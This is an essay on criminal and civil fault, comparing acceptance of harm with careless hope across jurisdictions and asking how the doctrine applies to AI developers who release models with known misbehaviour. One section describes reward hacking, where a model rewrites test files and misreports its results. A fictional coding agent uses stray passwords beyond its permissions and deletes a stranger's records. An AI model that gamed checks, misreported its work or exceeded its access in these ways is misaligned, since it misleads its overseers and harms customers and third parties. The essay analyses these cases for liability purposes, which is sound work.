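# When developers who know training can produce misbehavior count as accepting its harms

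## What it means to accept a harm rather than hope against it

Criminal courts grade a harmful act by the state of mind of the person who did it. A driver who runs someone down on purpose and a driver who glances away at the wrong moment may cause the same injury, but modern courts treat them differently. In the hard cases between these two, a person sees that an act may hurt someone and goes ahead without aiming to hurt anyone. Lawyers in much of continental Europe and Latin America ask whether that person accepted the harm or carelessly trusted that it would not happen. They call acceptance *dolus eventualis* and usually count it as a form of intention. Careless trust, or conscious negligence, is a lesser fault and often not a crime.

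An AI developer (the company that trains a model and decides whether to test, use or release it) knows that training sometimes produces behavior nobody asked for. It may also have records of such behavior in the model it is about to sell. If the model then injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the developer accepted that harm or hoped it would not happen.

### The ladder of fault

A roofer is stripping an old roof and throwing the tiles into the alley below. One breaks the shoulder of a woman walking past. We can keep the throw and the injury the same and change only the roofer's state of mind.

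Suppose first that he has quarreled with the woman, sees her coming and aims at her. He is acting purposely. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, a person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object".

Now suppose he has nothing against anybody and wants only to clear the roof, but it is market day and the alley is packed. He knows that a tile thrown into the crowd will hit someone. Even if he regrets hitting that person, he does so "knowingly" under the Code, a term that requires awareness that the result is "practically certain".

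A roofer is working above an alley he cannot see, where people pass only now and then. He realizes that a tile might hit someone and thinks, "If it does, it does. I want to finish before the rain." Under article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), he acts wilfully because he regards the harm as possible and "accepts this". Thommen (2018), in *Criminal Law*, describes such an offender as indifferent to whether the harm occurs.

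A roofer in the same quiet alley may also think that a tile might hit someone, but tell himself, without checking, that nobody walks there at this hour and that he would hear footsteps anyway. This is conscious negligence. If he never thinks about the alley at all, this is unnoticed carelessness. Under the Code, it amounts to negligence if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and his failure to see it fell grossly short of a reasonable person's care.

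The roofer who accepts a possible harm and the roofer who hopes it won't happen are equally aware of the risk, and only their will differs. Marković identifies this as the main difficulty of the subject in *Eventualni umišljaj i razgraničenje sa svesnim nehatom*, an article on Serbian law. The boundary is awkward because courts can't observe the will directly. They have to infer acceptance from outward facts, such as how likely the harm was and what precautions the defendant took.

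More evidence that a defendant knew of the risk therefore does not automatically show acceptance rather than conscious negligence. Knowledge rules out unnoticed carelessness, and at its strongest it amounts to practical certainty. Between those two points, it supports a finding of acceptance indirectly, by making it harder to believe that the defendant honestly trusted the harm would not occur.

### Where recklessness cuts across the ladder

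Lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States and England use one large category, recklessness, between knowledge and negligence, and do not divide it by whether a person accepted the harm or hoped against it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The shrugging roofer fits that description, and the hopeful one usually does too.

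| The roofer's state of mind | German classification | US classification |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intention | Purpose |
| Certain knowledge | Intention | Knowledge |
| Acceptance | Intention | Recklessness |
| Conscious negligence | Negligence | Usually recklessness |
| Unnoticed carelessness | Negligence | Negligence, if the lapse is gross |

Accepting a harm does not always amount to recklessness. A roofer who is reconciled to a freak accident may have accepted a harm without disregarding a *substantial* risk. A large risk can also be justifiable, as with an operation that is the patient's only chance. Because recklessness depends partly on the purpose of the conduct, a defendant with a useful product can argue that its usefulness helps justify the risk.

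In *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, Duff (2019) argues that recklessness is too broad because it puts one label on people whose fault differs in kind. He would borrow *dolus eventualis* from German law to separate them. He also argues that recklessness is too narrow in one respect. When a person fails to notice a risk because other people's safety counts for so little in his reasoning, that failure shows the same fault as deliberate risk-taking. If passers-by matter so little to the roofer that they never cross his mind, he is not obviously any better than the man who thought of them and didn't care. Awareness arguably matters because it puts a person in a position to do something about the risk. That seems right as far as it goes, but it has the uncomfortable result of favoring anyone who arranges not to be aware.

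Comparative lawyers disagree about how recklessness corresponds to the civil-law categories of acceptance and conscious negligence. Of the scholars Finnin (2012) surveys in *Mental Elements under Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, Kai Ambos places recklessness somewhere between the two, Albin Eser considers it closer to conscious negligence because it lacks any element of will, and Antonio Cassese equates it with acceptance. Finnin thinks recklessness does involve the will, but to a lower degree. Taylor (2004), in *Concepts of intention in German criminal law*, treats *dolus eventualis* as the German approximation of recklessness, so "intention" in a German judgment covers conduct an English lawyer would call reckless. A war crimes trial chamber, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, held that large-scale killings which Americans would class as reckless murder would also meet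 the test for *dolus eventualis*, but that the concept excludes even gross negligence. Civil-law countries also differ among themselves. According to one account Finnin cites, France does not recognize acceptance as intention.

### What depends on the rung

In Germany and Switzerland, only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute expressly extends the offense to negligence. Statutes do this for killing and bodily injury, but not for ordinary property damage. So if the tile had smashed a parked car, German prosecutors could charge the roofer with property damage if he had accepted the damage, but not if he had trusted that the tile would miss. Duff contrasts the German offense with England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, which covers reckless as well as intentional damage. If the woman had died, German judges would ordinarily have to sentence a roofer who accepted her death to at least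 five years in prison. The maximum for negligent killing is five years, and judges can impose a fine instead. Acceptance can matter even when the tile misses, because a person can only attempt an intentional crime.

The difference between accepting a harm and hoping against it matters less to American prosecutors working under the *Model Penal Code*. Where an offense definition does not specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough, and proof of a higher state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Under the Code, the state of mind proved often determines the grade of the offense.

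Punitive damages are money that a civil court awards on top of compensation in order to punish. California, home to several of the largest AI developers, allows them under *Civil Code section 3294* for "malice", which means either an intent to injure or "despicable conduct" carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. (Oppression and fraud also qualify.) The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the ordinary civil standard. According to a 1994 California Supreme Court decision quoted in the notes to the state's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, conscious disregard without an intent to injure is not enough unless the conduct is also despicable, in the sense of base, vile or contemptible. The California standard is therefore closer to acceptance than to bare recklessness.

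A company also knows things only through its people. For a corporate employer, section 3294 requires that an officer, director or managing agent had the guilty knowledge, committed the wrong, or authorized or ratified it. A junior engineer's worried note in a log therefore proves little until someone with authority has read it. The problem is greater in Germany, where only human beings can commit crimes and a prosecutor must name the manager.

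Liability insurance covers carelessness but not deliberate harm. German insurance law frees the insurer when the policyholder caused the damage intentionally, and intention there includes acceptance. California law bars coverage for an insured's "wilful" acts but preserves it for negligence, and the state's courts do not let insurers pay punitive damages. An injured plaintiff may thus have a reason not to prove that the defendant accepted the harm, because that finding can release the insurer and leave only the defendant's own assets to pay the claim.

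Ordinary compensation usually requires much less than proof that the defendant accepted the harm. Foreseeability, which is easily confused with actual foresight, concerns what a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected, whether or not the defendant expected it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) traces the concept through contract and tort. Under the UN convention on international sales, a party in breach owes damages only for loss that it foresaw or "ought to have" foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi worry that some AI systems behave so unpredictably that their harms fail even this test, leaving victims with no one to sue. A developer with a file of warnings presents the opposite problem, because the dispute is over what the company did foresee and how it regarded that prospect.

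### How training produces behavior nobody programmed

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous quantities of existing writing and code. Many then train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning, which runs roughly as follows:

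1. Engineers give the model a task and let it make many attempts.
2. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each attempt.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that what the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more probable, and what it did in low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest version the strength of the push is proportional to the attempt's score minus the average score.
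4. The engineers repeat this over a great many tasks.

The engineers choose the tasks and the grader. They do not write the behavior.

Suppose a model is trained to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and each attempt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Out of 100 attempts, 90 fail, 4 repair the fault, and 6 rewrite the test file so that the tests always pass. The average score is 0.1, so each of the ten passing attempts gets a push of +0.9 and each failure a push of −0.1. Each rewrite gets the same push as each repair, and there are more rewrites, so after enough rounds the model may rewrite tests habitually. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend.

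Deception can arise in the same way. Here, a model deceives when its words or actions give people a false belief and doing so helps its score or its task. If the grader reads the model's own summary of its work, and "all tests pass" scores better than "I could not fix the fault, so I changed the test", training reinforces the misleading summary. Penalties help only when the grader detects the deception, so well-hidden deception is still rewarded. This account doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions.

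A capability surprise occurs when a model turns out to be able to do something its developer had not expected or tested for. Skills carry over between tasks, so an agent that has learned to trace faults through unfamiliar code has learned much of what it needs to find a security hole, even if no engineer ever set it that task. Testers also check only for the capabilities they think of, and a customer with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model than they did.

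So when a model does harm in one of these ways, there may be no line of code and no instruction to hold against anyone. What a court can examine is a series of decisions by people:

- whether to continue a training run after the logs show something like rewritten tests, or to stop and repair the grader;
- which dangers to test for, and how hard to look;
- whether to use the model internally, on the company's own code and servers, before any outsider has it;
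- whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions and monitoring;
- how to respond to an alarm once the model is in use.

A developer's knowledge changes between these points, and courts judge its state of mind at the time of the decision. A company might be merely careless when it releases a model, but be accepting the harm two months later when it reads the third incident report and leaves the model running. A developer that strongly suspects a fault and avoids the test that would confirm it may be accused of wilful blindness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

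### A developer with one bad result in ten thousand

Northmoor, a fictional company, sells a coding agent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines agentic AIs as systems "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision" and warns that reckless attitudes toward risk in such systems can expose developers to legal liability. Northmoor's customers give the agent a programming job, access to their code, and a list of the files and servers it may touch. Before release, Northmoor finds that the agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of 10,000 test tasks. In a typical case, it reaches a locked server, finds a password left in an old file, and logs in. The executives read the safety team's report on this and release the agent. Months later, at a customer's site, the agent uses a stray password to enter another company's database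 and deletes records there.

Nobody at Northmoor wanted this harm, so the company did not cause it on purpose. Nor was it unaware of the risk, since it had a written record of the problem. Whether it was practically certain that someone would suffer depends on how many tasks customers run. If it was not, Northmoor either accepted the harm or was consciously negligent. An American criminal court would ask whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and Northmoor would cite the 9,999 tasks that went well in its defense.

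A prosecutor cannot prove that Northmoor accepted the harm just by showing that it knew training by reward can produce misbehavior and released the agent anyway. Everyone who trains models this way knows that, including the most careful developer, just as every car maker knows that people will die in its cars. If this knowledge were enough, every release would count as intentional harm, and the argument could not identify the releases that deserve the name. Nor can Northmoor's lawyers defend it by arguing that no one could have predicted this task, this password or this database. A developer can accept a harm without foreseeing its details, as the roofer did without knowing who would be in the alley.

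The case therefore depends on what Northmoor knew beyond the common knowledge of its trade. It knew that this particular agent, and not just agents in general, used passwords without permission. It may or may not have known how much damage that could do, whether the fix its engineers proposed would work, or how often the same thing would happen outside the test environment. The question is which of these further facts would entitle a court to disbelieve the company's claim that it trusted nothing would go wrong, and who must have known them at the time of which decision.

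## How courts tell acceptance from careless hope

Most of the leading cases on acceptance concern robbers and drivers, not companies. They are still relevant to Northmoor because in those cases, too, the defendant plainly knew of the danger and the dispute was over how he regarded it. In *Der subjektive Unrechtstatbestand (Teil 1)*, Hefendehl (2024) warns law students that inferring an attitude from outward circumstances, as judges must, is very problematic. Some scholars have responded by refining the description of the attitude judges should look for, while others would prefer that judges stop looking for one.

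### Five tests and one shot

In 1911 the German lawyer Lacmann posed a puzzle that students still have to solve. A man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of the hand of the young woman who runs the shooting gallery without hurting her. He fires and hits her hand. Suppose he knew that about three in ten such shots would hit her hand.

The simplest test looks only at what the marksman knew. Under the possibility theory, anyone who recognizes a concrete possibility of harm and acts anyway has accepted it, so the marksman injured her intentionally. But people who are consciously negligent also recognize the possibility, so this test leaves no cases of conscious negligence. Requiring a probability instead of a possibility restores that category, but nobody can fix the threshold or say whether three in ten is enough. Hefendehl sees no real improvement. *The degree of foresight in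 dolus eventualis* (Hoctor, 2013) considers a related question in South African law, whether foreseeing any possibility of harm is enough or the possibility must be of a particular strength.

A high threshold would also conflict with decided cases. In the 1980s the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on the case of a man who knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex with a partner who did not know. According to *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*, people at the time estimated the risk of infection as relatively low, yet significant. The court held that he had accepted injuring his partner but not causing their death, because taking a life requires overcoming a stronger inner resistance. So a person can accept a harm even when its probability is low, and can accept one harm from an act while carelessly hoping that a worse one won't happen.

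German courts look at attitude as well as knowledge. When the BGH (2018) ruled on two Berlin street racers, it required that the defendant recognize death as a possible and not entirely remote result. He can accept that result even if he finds it unwelcome, so long as he resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal. If he trusts that no one will die, he is merely negligent, but only if that trust is serious and not just vague. The marksman therefore accepted the injury if he thought "I may well hit her, but I need the money", but not if he was sure of his aim that evening. Some scholars would look for indifference toward the victim instead, but Hefendehl objects that this comes close to punishing people for their character.

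In 1890, Reinhard Frank tried to test a defendant's attitude by asking whether he would still have acted if he had been certain of causing the harm. The man would not have fired if he had been certain of hitting her hand, because hitting it would lose him the bet. Under Frank's test, he therefore did not accept the injury, and neither does anyone else whose plan fails if the harm occurs, however little they care about the victim. This result is hard to defend. The test also requires judges to decide what a person would have done in a situation he never faced, and a judge with little else to go on may rely on an impression of his character.

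Rolf Herzberg proposed in 1986 that judges should examine the danger rather than the will. He calls a danger shielded if someone can still prevent the harm by paying attention, and unshielded if only luck can prevent it. On this view, a marksman acts intentionally if he understands that nobody can protect a young woman from his bullet once he fires. But when a driver heads straight for a policewoman at a roadblock, trusting that she is fit and experienced enough to jump aside, her alertness at least partly shields her. Hefendehl replies that the test suits killing and injury better than other crimes, and that someone who takes no precautions may still honestly trust that all will be well.

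*Der Vorstellungsinhalt des dolus eventualis* (Puppe, 1991) begins with a passage from the seventeenth-century jurist Benedict Carpzov. He wrote that a man who strikes with a sword meaning only to wound cannot deny an intention to kill, because he knows or ought to know that nobody can determine in advance how severe a sword wound will be. Puppe similarly proposes that judges ask whether the danger the defendant recognized was so great that a reasonable person would take the risk only if they accepted the result. If the marksman has a three in ten chance of hitting the hand, his private confidence does not help him, whereas an expert who hits it once in ten thousand shots might be merely negligent. The test is attractive because defendants cannot use self-deception as an excuse, but judges must still decide how great a danger is great enough, and they may treat someone who sincerely but foolishly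 trusted that no harm would follow as an intentional offender.

The tests also divide over Northmoor's release of its coding agent.

| Test | The marksman | Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a possibility | Accepted the harm | Accepted the harm |
| Attitude | Depends on whether he trusted his aim | Depends on why its executives thought the release was safe |
| Frank's counterfactual | Did not accept it | Probably did not, if certain damage would have made the release pointless |
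| Herzberg's shielding | Accepted it | Depends on whether anyone could still stop the agent |
| Puppe's reasonable person | Accepted it | Depends on how much damage one failure could do and how many tasks customers run |

### The strap and the race

The robbers in the German leather-strap case wanted to overpower an acquaintance and steal from him. They first considered strangling him unconscious with a strap, realized that this might kill him, and decided to hit him with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. In 1955 the BGH upheld their convictions for murder. The death was extremely unwelcome to them, but the court held that a person can approve of a result in the legal sense without liking it, if he resigns himself to it because he cannot otherwise get what he wants. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* treats the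 decision as a turn toward knowledge, under which it was enough that the men recognized the danger and did not desist.

The sandbag is important to anyone who keeps safety records because choosing it proved that the robbers knew the strap was dangerous. If they had never looked for a gentler method, they could have claimed that the danger had not occurred to them. By using the strap after the sandbag failed, they showed that they were willing to accept that danger.

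At 12:30 a.m. on 1 February 2016, two men, called H and N in the judgments, raced each other through central Berlin. Both drove through a red light at a junction where buildings hid the traffic coming from the right. H was driving at 160 to 170 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when he hit a car that was crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene. The Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder in 2017, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) quashed the convictions in 2018.

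One of its reasons was that intention has no legal significance if it forms after the last chance to act differently. The trial judges had found that the racers accepted a death "at the latest now", as they entered the junction, but they had also found that by then neither man could have avoided the collision.

The BGH also objected to the trial judges' reason for dismissing the danger to the drivers themselves, which was that people who drive such cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that no such rule of experience exists and that nothing showed these two men felt that way. Courts must look at all the circumstances of the individual case, and cannot infer intention, or its absence, from a defendant's membership of a group such as street racers. For the same reason, a prosecutor could not prove that a developer accepted a model's harms by arguing that AI developers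 as a class do.

At the second trial, in 2019, the judges found that H had decided earlier, coming out of a bend about 250 meters before the junction, when he could still have braked. They convicted both men again. The BGH (2020) upheld H's murder conviction. He knew there was still traffic and that he could not see into the side street. He had told a traffic psychologist that he avoided this risk by day but took it at night. Winning in front of his acquaintances mattered so much to him that he maximized the danger. A crash would have lost him the race, so under Frank's counterfactual he probably would not have counted as accepting the harm, but the court did not think the trial judges needed to discuss that.

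The court overturned N's conviction because an agreement to race is not enough to show an agreement to kill. A third trial ended with his conviction for attempted murder. The court also rejected one of the trial judges' grounds for classing H's killing as murder. They had assumed that he also accepted the danger to pedestrians and other cars, without proof that he had foreseen it. A defendant accepts only the kinds of event he had in mind. So even if Northmoor's executives accepted that the agent would log in where it should not, they did not necessarily accept that it would delete a stranger's records.

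The 2020 ruling allows judges to find acceptance on facts like H's but does not oblige them to, because on appeal the BGH looks only for legal errors. It must let a trial court's finding stand even if a different one would have been more natural. In December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint against the ruling. Scholars had disagreed about the case from the start, and Kubiciel (2018) lists Herzberg and Puppe on one side and Tonio Walter firmly on the other.

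### Trust without a basis

The chief objection to attitude tests is that they favor optimists. If two equally poor marksmen each injure a woman while shooting at a glass ball in her hand, the one who expected to hit her is guilty of intentional injury, while the one who told himself he never misses is merely negligent. Both put her in the same danger, but the second escapes the graver charge because he thought less clearly. A company could deliberately encourage such optimism by rewarding managers who write reassuring memos.

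Courts disregard trust that rests on mere hopes rather than facts, a rule for which Hefendehl cites a 2021 BGH decision. H's case illustrates it best. He believed that he could see for kilometers at night and could always brake or swerve in time. But at his speed, with no view into the side street, no driving skill could have helped him, and he knew that he would be unable to react to a crossing car. Because he had given up control over the outcome, the BGH held, any trust in a last-second maneuver had no foundation.

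Lawyers can read this answer in two ways. It may be a point about evidence, that nobody could really have trusted in something so baseless and the defendant is probably lying. In that case, a defendant whose trust was sincere still goes free if the court believes him. Or it may be a point about definition, that baseless trust, however sincere, is not the kind that makes a person merely negligent. The 2020 judgment partly supports both readings. The BGH criticized the trial judges for dismissing H's irrational self-confidence just because it was not a serious mental disorder, which suggests that sincere delusions matter. It then upheld the conviction because the confidence had no basis.

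The second reading needs a limit, or it abolishes conscious negligence. Trust is careless when the grounds for it are poor, and it seems to differ from acceptance in having some grounds at all. In *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, Gaakeer discusses a Dutch coach driver who had stopped for a mother and her small son on a bicycle crossing. The mother reached the other side and made a gesture. The driver took it to mean that both were across, pulled away and killed the boy, who had fallen in the road. The Dutch courts treated the gesture as irrelevant to whether he had been careless, and Gaakeer disagrees with them. Nobody would say that the driver accepted the death, because he was relying on a real gesture, even though he misread it.

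### When the defendant would have died too

Someone who drives into a crossing car may be killed along with the people in it, which counts against finding that he accepted their deaths. Most people do not resign themselves to their own death for the sake of overtaking a car or getting to school on time. So if the driver saw the danger and went ahead, he probably trusted that there would be no collision. Since the same collision would endanger everyone, trusting that he would be safe from it meant trusting that the others would be too.

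In the Porsche case of 1996, the Dutch Supreme Court quashed a driver's conviction for intentional killing. He had been drinking, drove far too fast, ran red lights and overtook dangerously, until he hit an oncoming car head-on and killed people. Under Dutch law, the test was whether he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance of that result, and the evidence indicated that he had not. He had begun to overtake several times before the fatal attempt and had broken off each time, which suggested that he wanted to avoid a crash. The court also would not assume, without signs of it, that he had accepted a considerable chance of dying himself. According to *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*, German courts likewise treat overtaking just before the top of a hill as conscious negligence unless there are exceptional circumstances.

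Danger to the driver himself counts against intention only if he recognized it and cared about surviving. H was driving a modern car with airbags, and he expected to hit the weak side of another vehicle and suffer only slight injuries. The trial judges took the fact that he never wore a seat belt as further evidence that he felt safe. The BGH accepted this and held that only the kind of accident that actually happened matters, since a driver may accept hitting a pedestrian while trusting that he will not meet a truck. A motorcyclist is more exposed, and in a Bremen case decided on the same day as the first Berlin appeal, the BGH (2018) again treated a rider's awareness of danger to himself as a sign against intention. That reasoning fails for a person who does not care whether he lives. In a Hamburg case of 2019, translated as *Murder by Dangerous Driving*, a man fleeing the police in a stolen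 taxi drove into oncoming traffic. The BGH upheld his murder conviction because the trial court had found him as indifferent to his own survival as to anyone else's.

The same reasoning decided *Humphreys v The State* (2013) in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa. The defendant was a retired railway worker who drove fourteen children to school in a minibus. At a level crossing near Cape Town, he overtook a line of waiting cars, ignored flashing red lights, went around a lowered boom and drove in front of a train. Ten children died. The trial court convicted him of ten murders and four attempted murders and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

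The appeal judges agreed that Humphreys had foreseen the deaths. They thought anyone in their right mind would see what the lights and the boom were for. But a murder conviction also required that he had reconciled himself to the deaths, and they held that he had not. That would have meant accepting his own death too, and nothing suggested that he valued his life less than other people value theirs. In the court's words, "he took a risk which he thought would not materialise". The judges substituted culpable homicide, the South African offense of negligent killing, and reduced the sentence to eight years. They also set aside the attempted murder convictions, which required intention too. Foresight and acceptance are easy to confuse. De Rebus, a South African lawyers' journal, reported that Humphreys had not foreseen the consequences, although the court found that he had.

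The second reason for the decision is more troubling. Two of the surviving children testified that he had done the same thing twice before and got across safely. The boom came down about a minute before the train arrived, and crossing the line takes much less than that. The judges inferred that his earlier success had probably made him confident he could do it again. They added that it made no difference that his confidence was misplaced.

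The court was asking what the driver believed, and his two earlier safe crossings were fair evidence of that. They were weak evidence that crossing was safe. Even if one such crossing in three ended in a collision, a driver would complete his first two without one 44 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔). It is also odd that having already endangered children twice should help his case. German judges, who want trust to rest on facts, could have pointed to the spare minute and perhaps reached the same result.

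A lucky escape supports careless hope only if the defendant took it as proof of safety, and someone who records it as a near miss has taken it as a sign of danger. Northmoor's lawyers would naturally compare the 9,999 uneventful test tasks to safe crossings, but the comparison fails for the remaining task, in which the agent did what it should not have done and the company wrote it down. Northmoor's executives also cannot easily use the argument from danger to oneself, because they were not in the minibus. They may lose customers and reputation after an incident, but a business can insure against such losses or weigh them against revenue, and people accept them far more readily than their own deaths.

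### Recklessness and wilful blindness

The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa thought that the trial judge in *Humphreys* had made a mistake about the word "reckless". South African courts sometimes use it to mean reconciled to the result, but the trial judge seemed to have used it to mean very careless. The appeal judges agreed that Humphreys was extremely reckless in that second sense.

He would have been reckless in an American court too, since recklessness under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* does not depend on whether he was reconciled to the deaths or trusted that the train would miss. Optimism is a defense only if the defendant has persuaded himself that there is no appreciable risk. Attitude does matter for murder, however. The Code treats a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and to prove that, a prosecutor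 will need much the same evidence as a German one.

English law reached a similar position in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left, expecting the paper to burn itself out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under a 1981 precedent, a court could convict them because a reasonable adult would have seen an obvious risk, even if the boys had not. The House of Lords overruled that precedent and quashed the convictions. For criminal damage, a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

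In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers, the US Supreme Court considered a defendant that had avoided finding out whether it was infringing a patent. A Hong Kong company copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. SEB accused the company of inducing others to infringe its patent, and had to show that the company knew of the infringement. The court borrowed the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law and held that the company's wilful blindness counted as knowledge. Under this doctrine, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected the lower court's looser standard, under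 which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough.

So a developer is not wilfully blind just because it skips a test. Its engineers may have run out of time or never thought of the test. The case is different if they strongly suspect that the agent uses stray passwords and a manager cancels the test because a bad result would have to go into the release report. Even then, wilful blindness counts only as knowledge of the fault, and someone must still show how the company regarded the harm that might follow. German law has no exact equivalent, because a defendant must actually have recognized the possibility of harm. Günther Jakobs has argued for treating some ignorance that comes from indifference as intention, but *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* presents his view as an exception.

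### Dangerous but permitted

A car maker knows statistically that its cars will kill someone. That knowledge alone does not make the business criminal, because the law permits some risks for their benefits. German lawyers usually ask whether a risk was permitted before they consider the defendant's state of mind. If a driver obeys the traffic rules and a child runs out in front of the car, the driver has created no unpermitted risk, so it does not matter that he knew such things happen. Wolfgang Frisch went further in 1983 and defined intention as knowledge of an unpermitted risk. Hefendehl objects that this definition leaves the real question, which risks the law permits, to be settled elsewhere.

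American and English courts put the same consideration into the words "unjustifiable" and "unreasonable". A product's usefulness can answer a charge of recklessness only if it justifies the particular risk that the defendant ran. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for ordinary negligence that makes this clearer. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm that it would remove, and L the size of the loss.

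Suppose Northmoor could make its agent ask a person before using any password it had not been given. The delays to customers would cost $200,000 a year, and the yearly chance of a $50 million loss would fall by two percentage points. P × L, the expected loss avoided, is then $1 million a year, five times the burden, so Northmoor should have taken the precaution. The agent's usefulness, however great, is irrelevant to this calculation because Northmoor could have sold the agent with the precaution. It would matter if the only way to remove the danger were to withdraw the product. Failing Hand's test makes Northmoor negligent, but it would be reckless only if it was also aware of the risk and its lapse was gross.

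Speed limits and licensing rules roughly mark where permitted risk ends for drivers. Where a new technology has no such rules, courts must infer the limit from the available precautions and their cost. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose changing the liability rules to account for AI's social utility. Such a change would be easier to defend if it covered the risks that remain after sensible precautions, but not those a developer could have removed cheaply.

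### The signs of acceptance

Courts weigh the following signs together, based on the circumstances when the defendant could still have acted differently. The last sign comes from common-law cases and concerns what the defendant knew, while the others bear more directly on acceptance.

1. How likely and how serious the harm looked to the defendant. Great and obvious danger points toward acceptance, though the BGH never treats it as conclusive.
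2. How specific the warning was, and how the defendant reacted. The robbers had already rejected the strap as too dangerous when they picked it up again.
3. Whether precautions were in place, or anyone could still step in, once the defendant had acted. H had left himself no way to avoid a crossing car.
4. What facts the defendant's trust rested on. Poor grounds suggest conscious negligence, and a complete lack of grounds suggests acceptance.
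5. How the same risk had turned out before. Two safe crossings helped Humphreys because they made his confidence believable.
6. Whether the harm would also have struck the defendant. This counts against acceptance only if the defendant saw the danger to himself and cared about it.
7. How badly the defendant wanted the goal, and whether he had to run the risk to reach it. H could win only by driving flat out at a red light.
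8. Whether the defendant drew back as the danger grew. The Porsche driver had repeatedly broken off overtaking. N took his foot off the accelerator 90 meters before the crash and then pressed it down again.
9. Whether the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it, as the fryer company did with its lawyer.

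## Manufacturers who kept selling after warnings

Unlike a racing driver, who decides alone and within seconds, company managers may take months over a decision and leave behind meeting minutes, test reports and budgets. Judges and juries in Germany, Italy and the United States have used these records to decide how managers regarded dangers they had been warned about. The verdicts differ, partly because the managers knew different things and partly because the courts applied different rules.

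### The leather spray

In late autumn 1980, customers of a German shoe-care company began to report that its leather sprays had made them ill, with fever, coughing and trouble breathing. Doctors found fluid in their lungs. Some patients needed intensive care, but most soon recovered fully.

According to the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990) of the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), the court that later dealt with the Berlin street racers, the company investigated at once. Its staff found no manufacturing fault in returned cans, but they noticed that one spray had contained more silicone oil since mid-1980. The company reversed that change in early 1981, but people still fell ill. It then removed the silicone oil altogether, and in March it went back to a former supplier of resins. Reports continued, now about a second brand as well. In mid-April the company stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but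 it resumed after a few days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting solely about the injuries. The chief chemist told them that nothing so far indicated that the sprays were toxic, so there was no reason for a recall. He suggested improving the warnings on the cans and hiring an outside institution to do more tests. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall, a sales stop or a public warning only if the tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of two sales subsidiaries heard about the decision afterwards and adopted it. More customers fell ill, and nobody ever identified the harmful substance. The company began a recall in September 1983, after the federal health office and a ministry intervened.

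The regional court in Mainz convicted four managers of negligent bodily injury for harm before the meeting and of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offense, for harm after it. The negligence convictions concerned four people injured between 14 February 1981, when a report reached the company, and the meeting. The court convicted two managers in all four cases, one in three and one in a single case. For 38 injuries after the meeting, it found that the managers had accepted the harm. Two received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months, one a suspended sentence of a year, and the fourth a fine. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these findings of guilt in 1990, although it treated each man's negligent injuries as one offense instead of several. It acquitted the chief chemist, whom the Mainz court had convicted of aiding the directors by advising them badly.

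By 12 May, the directors had the full history, had considered a recall and had decided to wait for proof, though no laboratory result separates this period from the earlier one. The judgment gives little support to the idea that a meeting of this kind turns negligence into acceptance. The judges approved the finding of acceptance in a single sentence that refers to what the defendants knew, and did not examine how they regarded the injuries. They also did not overturn the view that the directors had wrongly believed they had no duty to act, a mistake that counted in their favor but did not excuse them.

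In their defense, the directors had commissioned tests, improved the warnings and followed their expert's advice, which looks more like careless trust than indifference. The best answer is probably that every earlier remedy had failed. They had changed the formula and then the supplier, and customers were still going to hospital. Further tests might explain the injuries but would not prevent more of them, and a better label on new cans could not help someone who bought an old one.

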